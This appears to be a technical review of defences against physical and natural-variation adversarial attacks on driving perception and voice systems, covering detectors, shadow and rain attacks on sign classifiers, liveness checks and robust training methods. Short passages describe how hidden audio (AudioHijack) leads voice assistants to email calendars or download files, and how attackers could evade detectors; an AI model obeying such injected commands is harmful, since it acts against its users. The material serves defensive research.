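*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for driving programs that use three cameras with overlapping views. A small neural network compares the three pictures with one another and with those from the previous moment. It was trained to recognise three attacks in a driving simulator: sound waves that disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture, electromagnetic interference that adds coloured stripes, and digital noise that creates "ghost" objects. The detector classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, and each check took 0.16 milliseconds on a graphics card.

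The perfect score is weak evidence that the detector would catch a prepared attacker. The network had trained on 6,726 examples of the same three attacks, and Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers didn't know about the detector. They argue that evading it would take extremely precise sound or electromagnetic patterns. That is reasonable for the two hardware attacks, but it doesn't apply to the ghost objects, which are digital. The team also tried anomaly detectors that hadn't trained on examples of the attacks. These recognised the blur every time but couldn't tell the other two attacks from clean pictures.

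A real shadow would probably be harder for this kind of detector to catch. The three attacks corrupt the picture inside the camera or afterwards, so they can make overlapping views or successive frames disagree. A shadow on a sign is part of the scene, as is fog, so every camera facing the sign records it. Water on one lens is an exception, because the other cameras wouldn't record it. For shadows and fog, a different type of sensor or a map gives more independent evidence than another camera.

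### Comparing a sign with its past

A roadside attacker can't easily change archived photographs of a road sign. Etim (2024), in *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification*, used Google Street View to find earlier pictures of the same sign. The defense classifies the current picture and three old ones, then takes the majority label.

In a test on five US signs with digitally added shadows, the classifier misread all five with 78% to 94% confidence, but the vote corrected every one. A classifier retrained on shadows got only two right. The voting method would work equally well against a patch of light or a leaf, because it doesn't rely on recognising the disguise.

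Five signs is a very small sample, and the result was almost guaranteed once the classifier had read all 15 old photographs correctly, because three matching votes always beat one. For the same reason, the vote would overrule a speed limit that the authorities had really changed. Etim suggests issuing a warning when the old and new readings disagree, which avoids silently using an outdated limit but leaves the vehicle to decide what to do.

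The defence also needs the vehicle's correct location and an archive that covers the road. Etim assumed that the attacker couldn't alter the location data or the stored pictures, and didn't test an attacker who had planned for the defence. Such an attacker could choose a sign missing from the archive, such as a new one or a temporary one at roadworks. Picture quality is another problem, since the automatic download service often returned low-resolution images.

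### Does the shadow fit the sun, and the echo the room?

A vehicle can calculate the sun's position from the time and its own location. If the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a 2-metre post on level ground should cast a shadow about 3.5 metres long, pointing away from the sun. A program could look for shadows with the wrong length or direction, but nobody appears to have built this as a defence against adversarial shadows.

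A program that checks whether the light and shadows in an image are geometrically consistent would catch a shadow carelessly painted into the image, or a flashlight beam from an impossible direction. But the strongest outdoor shadow attack used cardboard in real sunlight, so its shadow is geometrically correct. To catch it, the program would have to find the object that cast the shadow and decide whether it belonged beside the road, which is much harder than checking geometry.

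A related check for sound uses echoes to detect replayed recordings. A live voice picks up the echo of one room, while a replayed recording usually carries two, from the room where the attacker recorded it and the room where the loudspeaker stands. Gaubitch and Looney, in *On the Role of Room Acoustics in Audio Presentation Attack Detection*, measured how unevenly the echo strengthens and weakens different frequencies. The standard deviation is typically about 5.6 decibels for one room and 8 decibels for two. They trained a neural network to estimate it from speech, without using any replay attacks as training examples.

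On a large test set with simulated rooms, the equal error rate was 22.37%. It fell to 1.04% in the best case, where both the original speaker and the loudspeaker were far enough from the microphones to produce plenty of echo. On real recordings from nine rooms, it was 36.28% overall and 16.39% in the best conditions. The check is easy to run because it needs only the recording, but at these error rates it could only be used alongside other evidence.

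Gaubitch and Looney didn't test an attacker who tried to avoid the check. But the error rate was already 33.43% in large simulated rooms with little echo and a nearby microphone. This suggests that an attacker could avoid the check by recording the victim from close by, or by using a computer-generated voice that has no echo until a loudspeaker plays it.

The check may miss tuned reverberation if the attacker uploads a file with a computed echo, because the sound may never pass through a second room. It may also flag an innocent podcast because a studio added echo. A detector might look for changes in AdvReverb's filter from one speech sound to the next, which don't happen in a room where nothing moves. Nobody appears to have tested such a detector, and an attacker could avoid it by using a single filter, though this would give them less control over the result.

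### Is a person speaking?

Liveness detection tests whether a voice comes from a person or a loudspeaker. A mouth and a loudspeaker shape sound differently, but the path through the room also changes the sound and can hide the difference. Meng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, reduced this problem by using the ring of microphones in a smart speaker. At each frequency, they computed

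A = std( log y₁, log y₂, …, log yₙ )

Here yₖ is the strength of the sound at microphone k, and std is the standard deviation across the ring. In their model, A depends on the sound itself and on how much the speaker's distance varies from microphone to microphone. With six microphones in a ring of 5 centimetres radius, the standard deviation of those distances stays close to 3.5 centimetres as the speaker walks around the room. With only two microphones, it ranges from zero to 5 centimetres, depending on the speaker's direction.

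The resulting system, ArrayID, was 99.84% accurate on the team's own recordings, which covered 14 playback devices. On another group's recordings it was 97.78% accurate, compared with 84.37% for the best earlier method. It needs no extra hardware on a speaker that already has enough microphones. Meng and colleagues also studied an attack that reshapes a recording to imitate live speech, but its inventors designed it to defeat checks that use a single microphone, not a ring of microphones.

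Liveness detection suits a system that should accept commands only from a person in the room. It can't protect an assistant from AudioHijack when the user asks it to summarize a podcast, because a harmless podcast isn't live speech either. It also can't stop the TrojanRoom backdoor, because the attacker speaks in person.

An attacker can also target a detector of computer-generated speech directly. In *Malafide*, Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023) tuned a short filter against three such detectors and raised the detectors' equal error rates from between 0.7% and 3.3% to between 12% and 22%.

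### Defences for one effect

A simulated shadow multiplies the lightness of every pixel it covers by the same number k, so a pixel that was lighter than its surroundings stays lighter. Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, used this to protect road-sign classifiers. Their adaptive threshold compares each pixel s with T, a weighted average of the small area around it, and makes the pixel white if s > T and black otherwise. Inside a shadow, the comparison becomes k · s > k · T, which has the same result. For example, at k = 0.43, a pixel of 80 in an area that averages 60 becomes 34.4 in an area that averages 25.8, so it stays white. Only pixels along the shadow's border can change.

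The team also tried edge maps, which mark sharp changes in brightness. The classifier receives either map as a fourth channel, alongside the picture's red, green and blue, and trains on signs with random shadows. The table shows how often the shadow attack then succeeded on German signs.

| Shadow coefficient k | No defence | Adaptive threshold | Edge map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (very dark) | 97.37% | 26.18% | 24.59% |
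| 0.43 (average real shadow) | 90.47% | 23.37% | 21.98% |
| 0.70 (pale) | 66.73% | 21.43% | 14.54% |

When Zhong and colleagues retrained with random shadows, the attack still succeeded 71.62% of the time at k = 0.43. The maps therefore seem to add a lot, although Wang and colleagues also trained on rotated and shifted signs, which may have helped.

The attack searched for shadows by querying the defended classifier, so it could adapt to the defence. With edge maps, it needed 456 queries on average at a shadow darkness of k = 0.43, compared with 126 for the classifier retrained on random shadows. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by roughly one percentage point, to 98%. More than a fifth of the attacks still worked at this darkness, and Wang and colleagues consider the defence insufficient for critical tasks such as sign recognition.

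The same arithmetic suggests that an adaptive threshold would cope with smooth fog, which reduces the contrast between neighbouring pixels but doesn't change which is lighter. Rain streaks and projected patterns do change this, so the threshold may not cope with them. Some shadow attacks could also defeat the defence. The attack in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* uses a strip of sunlight inside a shadow to imitate a painted line, and an edge map would preserve the edges that mislead the detector. In that study, cleaning up the image before detection gave only limited protection.

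Another approach is to remove the shadows from a picture with a neural network before classifying it. This adds another model that an attacker can fool. The survey *Single-Image Shadow Removal Using Deep Learning* (2024) covers both shadow attacks and attacks on the removal networks. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Image Shadow Removal with Shadow-adaptive Attacks* (2024) tests such networks with noise that is weaker in the dark parts of the picture, where people would notice it more easily. For road signs, the most relevant question is whether a shadow tuned against the removal network and the classifier together would still work, and neither kind of attack tests this.

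Rain is easier to remove in one respect, because thin streaks leave much of the background visible. *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* describes two deraining networks trained on mixtures of tuned rain. Ordinary synthetic rain lowered the accuracy of the Inception v3 classifier from 95.9% to 54.5%, and the better network raised it to 85.8%. The same network trained without tuned rain raised it to 82.9%, so most of the benefit came from ordinary deraining. Three other classifiers recovered to between 87.6% and 88.7%.

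But the rain in this test was untuned. The researchers didn't report how well deraining worked against their own adversarial rain, or against rain tuned to withstand deraining. A network trained to remove streaks also won't necessarily remove fog, or restore what a large drop on the lens has hidden.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Some driving programs include a safety controller that restricts the neural network's actions. Sahu and colleagues compared Interfuser, which has such a controller, with Transfuser, which doesn't. The table gives their driving scores on one simulated route, where 100 means the car completed the route without violations.

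| Blur attack | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| Every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th frame | 18 | 26 |
| Every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The researchers credit the controller for Interfuser's smaller losses, but it didn't protect the car when every frame was blurred. Even without an attack, the controller made Interfuser drive so slowly and stop so often that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. The comparison is weak evidence for the controller because the two programs differ in other ways, and Interfuser scored a perfect 100 in three of the nine tests with electromagnetic interference, better than with no attack.

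The simplest limit on a voice assistant is to require the user's approval before it sends an email or downloads a file. Because Voxtral-Mini often asked for approval before emailing the user's calendar, the AudioHijack attack succeeded only 59% of the time on that task, compared with 83% and 95% on two other models. But when the attack tried to make Voxtral-Mini search the web or download a file, it succeeded at least 89% of the time.

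Chen and colleagues didn't test a fixed approval rule. Such a rule should be stronger if ordinary software enforces it, because a hijacked model can't then skip the approval request. A user who asked for a transcript would probably refuse an unexpected request to email a calendar to a stranger. But users may stop reading requests that appear too often, and an attacker who knew about the rule could try to make the action look like part of the user's task. Approval also can't prevent false information or a phishing link, because the harmful content is in the answer.

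## How does training on natural variation work?

A developer can train a model on pictures or recordings with many kinds of shadow, fog or echo until it gives the right answer despite them. Unlike filters, detectors and approval rules, this training changes the model itself. The result depends on which conditions the training includes and on whether the model has to do well on average or in the worst case.

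### Three training goals

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights (w), to lower a loss (ℓ), which measures how wrong an answer is. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. This loss is 0.11 if that probability is 90% and 1.61 if it is 20%.

Ordinary augmentation:

minimise over w: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ E_{d∼r} [ ℓ( G(x, d), y; w ) ] ]

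Norm-bounded adversarial training:

minimise over w: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖d‖ ≤ ε} ℓ( x + d, y; w ) ]

Model-based robust training:

minimise over w: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{d in D} ℓ( G(x, d), y; w ) ]

In all three formulas, x is a training picture, y is its correct label, and the outer E is an average over the training examples. G, a model of natural variation, takes a picture and a short list of settings d, such as the thickness and brightness of fog, and returns the same picture under those conditions. In ordinary augmentation, the program draws d at random from a probability distribution r. In model-based training, D is the set of settings that the developer allows. In norm-bounded training, d has one number for every pixel value, and ε limits its overall size.

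Ordinary augmentation averages over conditions, which can hide a rare one in which the model fails badly. The other two goals include a maximum. Finding it takes the same search an attacker would run, but the defender runs it during training and then corrects the model's weights.

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) proposed the model-based goal in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*. They point out that norm-bounded training is the special case G(x, d) = x + d. In practice, the two kinds of training search different regions. They used only two settings for small pictures of house numbers and eight for larger photographs, but a few settings can produce a dark shadow or thick fog, which norm-bounded training excludes with its usual noise limit of 8/255.

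### Where the model of variation comes from

Sometimes a developer can write G by hand. A G that rotates an image needs only an angle. One that recolours the background of a handwritten digit replaces the dark pixels with a chosen mix of red, green and blue. The triangular shadow that multiplies lightness by k is another G written by hand.

The haze equation can add fog to a photograph, but it requires distances that an ordinary photograph doesn't record. Robey and colleagues' claim that no formula exists for changing the weather in a photograph is therefore too strong for fog, though it is closer to the truth for snow.

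Their alternative is to learn G from two collections of photographs, such as road signs in clear weather (A) and road signs in snow (B). The photographs need no labels, and the same sign doesn't have to appear in both collections. Training looks for the G that minimises

distance( P_B, distribution of G(x, d) ), with x from A and d random

P_B is the distribution of the snowy pictures. Because d is random, one clear picture can become many snowy ones, from a dusting to a blizzard.

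This goal alone doesn't make G keep the sign the same, because a function that ignored x and produced a random snowy sign would match P_B perfectly. The design of the network has to prevent this. The researchers used MUNIT, an image-translation system that splits each picture into its content and a few numbers for its style, then rebuilds it with the same content and another style. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a thesis that restates the framework, explicitly requires G to leave the correct label unchanged for every allowed d.

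Developers can use a trained G on other pictures. A developer could train G to change day to night on European signs, then apply it to American ones. Developers can also chain two models of variation, for example by darkening a picture with one and then adding fog with the other.

### Three ways to search for hard conditions

Finding the exact worst d for every picture would take too long, so Robey and colleagues offer three approximations, each with a number k that sets how much computation it uses.

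Model-based data augmentation (MDA) draws k random settings per picture and trains on all the results. Model-based robust training (MRT), which shares its name with the overall goal, also draws k random settings but trains only on the draw with the highest loss. Model-based adversarial training (MAT) starts from d = 0 and takes k steps uphill:

d ← project( d + a · gradient of the loss with respect to d )

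Here a is the step size, and "project" moves d back to the nearest allowed setting if a step leaves D. MAT needs a G whose output changes smoothly with d, so it can't use a hard-edged shadow renderer. The other two algorithms work with any G. To preserve accuracy in ordinary conditions, all three also add the loss on the unaltered picture, multiplied by a λ between 0 and 1.

Suppose a sign classifier has a loss of 0.2 on a clear picture and these invented losses at four levels of fog:

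| Fog level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.9 |

The average is 1.0 and the worst case is 1.9. Suppose k = 2 for the two sampling algorithms, λ = 1, and the random draws are levels 1 and 3.

| Algorithm | Foggy pictures used | Foggy loss | Total with the clear picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | Levels 1 and 3 | 0.3 + 0.7 | 1.2 |
| MRT | Level 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| MAT | Level 2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
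| Exact worst case | Level 4 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

MAT starts in clear air and stops at level 2, because the loss is lower at the levels on either side. A larger step might have carried it past the dip at level 3. MRT missed level 4 by chance. It finds that level 44% of the time with two draws and 94% of the time with ten. The totals show which pictures will change the weights in this step, but they can't be used to rank the algorithms, because MDA adds up the losses on two foggy pictures.

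MRT's published pseudocode gives a weaker search than the one described in the text. The text describes finding the worst draw for each picture, but the pseudocode adds up the losses over each training batch and keeps the set of draws with the highest total. In a large batch, high and low losses nearly cancel out. If 64 pictures all had the losses in the example, the highest-loss set of ten batch draws would have an average foggy loss of about 1.11, compared with the 1.0 expected from random fog and about 1.85 from choosing separately for each picture. MRT as printed is therefore close to random augmentation, which may be why it scored within three percentage points of MDA in all 16 of the team's direct comparisons on transferring to new data and adapting to unlabelled data.

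### Learning from matched pairs

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, also learn the variation from data, but they require matched pairs, such as one room photographed under two lamps. The pairs show directly what should change and what should stay the same. Their method produces a set of possible pictures around each x:

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

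The generator g serves as G, and the short code z serves as d. The norm bound now applies to the code instead of the pixels, so a small change in z can alter the entire image.

The researchers used a conditional variational autoencoder to learn g. During training, one network takes both pictures of a pair and compresses the difference between them into a code, z. A second network rebuilds the changed picture from the original and z. A penalty keeps the codes close to a bell-shaped distribution that depends only on the original picture. After training, a developer can draw codes from that distribution without a second picture.

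Wong and Kolter propose two tests for S(x). It passes the "necessary subset" test if it contains something close to the real changed picture, which matters for worst-case training. It passes the "sufficient likelihood" test if random codes produce such pictures reasonably often, which matters for augmentation. A developer needs both tests because a set containing every possible picture would pass the first and still be useless. They prove that an autoencoder that fits its training data well enough satisfies both, but warn that real autoencoders may not reach the theoretical limits.

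The lighting experiment used about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lightings. On test scenes, the average error was 0.006 with the best code and 0.049 with random codes. The set of lighting changes that the codes produce can therefore contain a good imitation of a real change, even if random sampling seldom produces it.

The developer also has to choose the radius ε. In an experiment with blur, weather and digital distortions, Wong and Kolter used the radii that enclosed 25%, 50% and 75% of the codes for real examples. A larger radius would include more of the codes for real examples, but also more codes for which g had few examples to learn from.

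Matched pairs are easy to get when software creates the distortion but hard to get for real weather, because the cars and people on a street have moved by the time fog arrives.

### Getting most conditions right

Worst-case training can sacrifice ordinary accuracy to fix a condition that almost never occurs. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, suggest a middle course. They call a classifier h robust on a picture if

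P_{d∼r}[ h( x + d ) = y ] ≥ 1 − ρ

The tolerance ρ is the share of conditions that the classifier may get wrong. The paper's experiments use added noise, but the researchers note that the theory also covers models such as G, with G(x, d) replacing x + d. With ρ = 0.05, a sign classifier must be right in at least 95% of fog settings, weighted by how often r produces them.

Counting failures gives training no slope to follow, so the algorithm minimises the conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. It is the average loss over the worst share ρ of conditions:

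CVaR = min over a: a + E_{d∼r}[ max( ℓ − a, 0 ) ] / ρ

At the best value of a, only losses above a contribute to the second term. If the four fog levels above are equally likely and ρ = 0.5, the worst half has losses of 1.1 and 1.9, so the result is their average, 1.5. Setting a = 1.1 gives the same answer, since 1.1 + (0.8 / 4) / 0.5 = 1.5. With ρ = 1, the result is the average of all four losses, 1.0, and as ρ shrinks, it approaches the worst case, 1.9. The program estimates this result from random draws, adjusts a in a few steps, and trains the model on the draws whose loss exceeds a.

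This suits a car that meets random weather much better than one that faces an attacker, because the attacker chooses from the conditions that the tolerance leaves out. If a classifier fails for 1% of shadow positions, an attacker who tries 100 random positions has a 63% chance of finding a position where it fails. In an extreme case, the team's own classifier for small photographs labelled 93.8% of unaltered pictures correctly but only 0.7% after a gradient search for harmful noise. That search could adjust thousands of values, so a search over a few fog settings might do less damage.

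In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods and found that worst-case training usually improves accuracy under random perturbations too, but training for random perturbations helps much less against a worst-case search. They measure the share of perturbations that leave the answer correct, without a fixed tolerance. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to the field, uses a similar measure. Both measures require a distribution r of perturbations, and nobody knows the true distribution of shadows on road signs.

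A more recent method starts from harmful examples and then gives the most extreme ones less influence. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, weight each example in proportion to exp(−c · ℓ), where c is a positive constant. If the sampler returned the four foggy pictures above and c = 1, level 1 would get 43% of the weight and level 4 only 9%. The ideal goal is ordinary augmentation, approached through harder samples, although the researchers present the method as a form of adversarial training. This is because the quantity they maximise equals a constant minus c times the average loss under random noise. In practice, the weights are only approximate and the two methods can behave differently.

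### What the simulators leave out

All these methods need a supply of varied conditions. Physical simulators calculate how light or sound behaves, and learned generators imitate recordings.

For camera pictures, *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) describes a program that draws each raindrop separately, using models of its motion and brightness. Rain from generative networks may look convincing without obeying physics, according to the paper. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) combines the two approaches by using a generative network to change the scene and a physical model to draw the drops. A program that adds only rain streaks misses reflections on the road and drops on the lens. Simulated fog appears in the wrong places when the distance data contains errors.

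LiDAR needs a different simulation because fog also creates false points. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, start with a point recorded in clear air at distance R₀ and split the foggy signal into two parts:

P_fog(R) = exp(−2αR₀) · P_clear(R) + P_scatter(R)

The first term is the weakened reflection from the object, where α is the rate at which fog absorbs and scatters light. At α = 0.06 per metre, an object 30 metres away returns 2.7% of its clear-air signal. The second term is light that the fog reflects back. If the fog's peak is higher than the object's, the simulator moves the point to the distance of the fog's peak, which is usually much shorter than the true distance. This reproduces a pattern in real recordings, where false points are common in front of open space and rare in front of a nearby wall.

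Hahner and colleagues assume that fog is equally thick everywhere, so their simulator can't produce a fog bank that hides one car and leaves the next clear. They also had to approximate the sensor's optics because manufacturers don't publish the details.

*Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021) places random droplets or flakes in the laser's path to simulate rain, snow and some kinds of fog. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) scatters snow particles over a separate flat plane for each of the sensor's scan lines and calculates how they affect each beam. It also simulates wet ground. Because the planes are separate, the method apparently can't represent a single swirl of snow that crosses several scan lines.

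Simulated shadows usually have perfectly sharp edges. The sun is about half a degree wide in the sky, so the edge of a real shadow on a sign blurs by roughly one centimetre for every metre between the sign and the board casting the shadow. Training only on triangular shadows also leaves out shapes with more corners, which fooled classifiers more often.

For sound, developers convolve clean speech with impulse responses from a bank of recorded or simulated rooms. In a recorded bank, d is only an entry number, so there is no gradient to follow, but a program can still try several rooms and keep the one the model handles worst. The bank has to be large; the fake-speech detector got worse after training on a small one. A bank of fixed rooms also leaves out speakers who walk around and AdvReverb's filters, which change from one speech sound to the next.

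Newer systems generate whole driving videos. *Cosmos 3* (2026) includes a dataset from NVIDIA's Omniverse simulator that covers rare situations, including poor visibility in bad weather. The dataset's labels record the weather, time of day and road surface, but its videos use only nine maps and eight pedestrian models, so a network could learn those particular streets and pedestrians instead of a general rule.

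Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoAWG*, add bad weather to driving videos using a driving world model, a neural network that generates video of a road scene as it develops. They say earlier generators struggled to produce convincing weather while keeping the original labels usable. For example, if a generated storm erases a pedestrian, the label still marks a person there. Their system therefore gives extra protection to objects that matter for safety.

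*RealWeather* (2026) deals with the shortage of matched pairs by taking real videos of bad weather and generating an artificial clear version of each. It then trains a model to turn the clear version back into the real one, so the training target is real footage. But if the artificial clear video still has a wet road, the model may never learn to make a dry road wet.

Generating video is slow, so developers usually make a fixed collection before they train the classifier. They then no longer search for conditions that the current classifier handles poorly, and the training becomes ordinary augmentation. Using a fixed collection can also make comparisons unfair. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) points out that models trained on generated and then real video often get twice as much training as models trained on real video alone. When both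 got the same amount of training, the advantage of the earlier methods almost disappeared.

### How a gap in the model becomes a gap in protection

Suppose δ is the distance between a real foggy picture and the closest picture that G can make, and L is the fastest rate at which the classifier's loss can change with distance. Then

loss on the real picture ≤ worst loss within G + L · δ

If the worst loss within G is 0.4, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of at least 67% on every picture G can make. With δ = 0.1 and L = 20, the bound for the real picture is 2.4, which allows that probability to fall to 9%. Changes too faint to see can reverse a neural network's answer, so L can be very large, and a simulator that looks almost perfect to a person may still guarantee very little.

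In 2020, Robey and colleagues tested how the quality of a model of contrast changes affects the classifier trained with it. They saved the model at eight stages of its training, from 10 to 4,000 steps, and trained a classifier with each version. The earliest version produced noise and gave almost no protection, while later versions protected better. The experiment varied only how well the model imitated one known effect, so it doesn't show what happens when an attacker uses an effect the model leaves out.

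FogFool is an example of such an effect, because it adjusts fog at every pixel, while a typical fog simulator has a few settings for the whole scene. A developer could let G adjust fog at every pixel too, but the search during training would be nearly as large as for ordinary noise, and much of the fog could not occur in nature.

Training can also suffer if G allows too much variation. If G sometimes covers a sign completely in snow, no classifier can read the image, so the loss is high. Random augmentation uses such images only as often as they come up, but a worst-case search selects them for their high loss and trains the model to name a sign that nobody could see. This may be one reason the team's gradient method, the most thorough of its three searches, did worse than random sampling in most of the team's tests.

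## How much protection does training on natural variation give?

In the published experiments, training a model on conditions such as fog or shadows helps it a good deal in ordinary conditions, but less against an attacker who searches for a condition that makes it fail.

### Accuracy when nobody is attacking

The largest published gains date from 2020, when Robey and colleagues tested their model-based training on ImageNet-C, a collection of everyday photographs with snow, frost, fog and other effects added by software. On parts of the collection, their classifiers were up to 30 percentage points more accurate than those trained by other methods. These classifiers were much smaller than today's pretrained models.

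The same team also tested whether training on mild weather helps in severe weather. They used CURE-TSR, a collection of road-sign pictures graded from 0 (clear) to 5 (a blizzard, in the case of snow). Their model of natural variation learned each effect from unlabelled pictures at levels 0 and 2, and they then trained a classifier on clear signs and versions of them generated by the model. For comparison, they trained two other classifiers on labelled pictures from both levels, one in the ordinary way and one with norm-bounded adversarial training. The table shows the percentage of level 5 signs each classifier identified correctly.

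| Effect | Ordinary training | Norm-bounded training | Model-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9 | 61.8 | 70.7 |
| Haze | 47.5 | 53.4 | 70.1 |
| Rain | 66.9 | 60.5 | 74.8 |
| Loss of colour | 78.8 | 64.9 | 89.4 |

Model-based training gained 8 to 23 points over ordinary training, although neither classifier had trained on real examples above level 2. Robey and colleagues say the comparison favours the competing methods, which had labels for the level 2 pictures. But their own classifier also had an advantage, because the model of variation can produce any number of versions of each sign, some perhaps harsher than level 2. The gain may come mostly from this variety and only slightly from selecting hard cases, since their published algorithm is close to random augmentation.

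Speech systems benefit as well. In *ECAPA-TDNN Embeddings for Speaker Diarization*, Dawalatabad, Ravanelli and colleagues (2021) trained a speaker recogniser for programs that determine who spoke when in a meeting. They trained it on each sentence together with copies altered by adding echo, noise or both, slightly changing the speed, or removing pieces. Without the copies, the program had an error rate of 7.45%, roughly the share of speaking time it credited to the wrong person. Standard training on the copies lowered this to 4.51%, and putting all the copies of a sentence into the same training batch lowered it to 3.01%. The gain was smaller when the program was given the number of speakers in advance (from 3.92% to about 2.65%). These figures cover all the alterations together, so they don't show how much the echo contributed.

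Large pretrained models have presumably seen a lot of natural variation, because they learn from enormous collections of pictures. The relighting study by Liu and colleagues gives some idea of how much this protects them, since the team did not retrain any of the models. On average, the four versions of CLIP lost about half as much accuracy under random lighting as under tuned lighting. Six models that answer questions about pictures averaged 60% with the original photographs, 51% under random lighting and 37.5% under tuned lighting.

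One of those six, a version of BLIP-2, answered 54% of the questions correctly with the original photographs, 51% under random lighting and 33% under the tuned lighting. Someone who tested it only under random lighting would have concluded that lighting hardly affects its accuracy.

### Training on random shadows

The clearest test against an attack that searches for the most harmful variation comes from the shadow attack on road signs. Zhong and colleagues wanted to train their classifiers on the most harmful shadow for each sign, but searching for it on every sign in every round of training would have taken too long. Instead, they added a random triangular shadow of random darkness to each training picture. They then searched for new shadows to fool the retrained classifiers, with the darkness set to the average of real shadows (k = 0.43).

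| | US signs, before | US signs, after | German signs, before | German signs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that failed | 1.73% | 40.93% | 9.53% | 25.57% |
| Average queries per successful attack | 91 | 850 | 127 | 465 |
| Accuracy on ordinary signs | 99.63% | 99.56% | 99.00% | 98.91% |

This is a real improvement, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. But the attack still succeeded on 59% of the US signs and 74% of the German ones, so this training is not enough on its own. The US classifier was easier to fool than the German one before the training but harder afterwards, and the paper doesn't explain why.

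Wang and colleagues, who proposed the edge-map defence, found that training reduced the attack's success rate on the German classifier from 97% to 84% for very dark shadows (k = 0.20) and from 67% to 45% for pale ones (k = 0.70). At average darkness, they found that 28.38% of attacks failed, compared with 25.57% in the original paper, so differences of about three points between defences don't mean much.

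They list 126 queries for the retrained German classifier at average darkness, but that row is almost certainly mislabelled, because nearly every number in it matches the counts that Zhong and colleagues published for the classifier before retraining. The error makes it look as if retraining didn't slow the attacker at all. The edge-map defence's 456 queries should instead be compared with 465 for the retrained classifier. Edge maps stopped many more attacks than random shadows alone did, but they didn't increase the number of queries that successful attacks needed.

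### Why a search finds what training leaves behind

If 1% of all possible shadows make a classifier misread a certain sign, an attacker who tries 100 at random has a 63% chance of success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Now suppose that training removes nine-tenths of the harmful shadows, leaving 0.1%. The classifier's accuracy under random shadows rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the attacker's chance in 100 tries falls to

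1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

An attacker who keeps going for 850 tries gets back to

1 − 0.999⁸⁵⁰ ≈ 57%

If training makes harmful shadows ten times rarer, an attacker who tries shadows at random needs about ten times as many attempts to find one, which may not deter a patient attacker.

A guided search needs far fewer tries than a random one because it uses the results of earlier tries to choose the next. If only one of 1,000 possible shadow positions fools the classifier, 30 random tries will find it 3% of the time. A guided search can find it every time in about 30 tries if the classifier's confidence in the correct answer falls steadily as the shadow gets closer to that position. The attacker tries every hundredth position, keeps the one with the lowest confidence, tries ten positions spread around it, and then tries the ten nearest to the best of those.

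Real confidence scores vary less smoothly than this, which is why the shadow attack uses a swarm of candidates and restarts when it gets stuck. Still, training on random shadows does not specifically remove the gradual drops in confidence that the search follows. It lowers the average loss on typical shadows, and a small region of harmful shadows adds very little to that average, even when combined with the falling confidence around it.

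If a system returns only its final answer, the attacker has no confidence scores to guide the search for a harmful shadow. The attacker is then closer to guessing, so training that makes harmful shadows rarer helps more. This holds only if the attacker can't practise on a similar model.

The percentages above also hold only if every sign is equally vulnerable, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that 2% of shadows are harmful for half of the signs and none are harmful for the rest. The average is still 1%, but 100 random tries succeed on only 43% of signs, and more tries can't raise that above 50%.

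Two published results suggest that signs and pictures do differ in this way. *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* reports that its simulated raindrop attack succeeded on 63.4% of pictures with 25 random starting points and 67.1% with 35. If all the pictures had been equally vulnerable, the second figure should have been about 75%. When Zhong and colleagues tested the German classifier before its retraining, their attack still failed on nearly 7% of signs, even with up to 100 restarts. Some of those signs may have had no harmful triangle at that darkness.

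The failed attacks on the retrained classifiers are therefore hard to interpret. Training may have made some signs safe from any triangular shadow, or it may have made harmful shadows so rare that the search ended before finding one. The standard attack allowed only five restarts. The ninefold rise in queries on US signs suggests that many of the successes came late, so a longer search would probably succeed on more signs.

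### Raindrops in software and on glass

The raindrop study added simulated drops to a random half of the training pictures in each round, then tested the trained classifiers against both simulated and real drops. The table shows how often the drops fooled the classifiers.

| Pictures | Simulated drops, before | Simulated drops, after | Real drops, before | Real drops, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
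| Everyday photographs | 64.5% | 29.0% | 92.0% | 69.0% |
| Chinese road signs | 72.6% | 18.2% | 54.0% | 27.0% |
| German road signs | 66.6% | 23.5% | 59.0% | 37.0% |

Training removed between 55% and 75% of the successful attacks that used simulated water drops, but only 25% to 50% of those that used real ones, so only part of the protection carried over from simulation.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers counted successes. A test with real water drops counted as a success if the model failed on a single frame of a five-second video, and trying that many frames has much the same effect as a random search.

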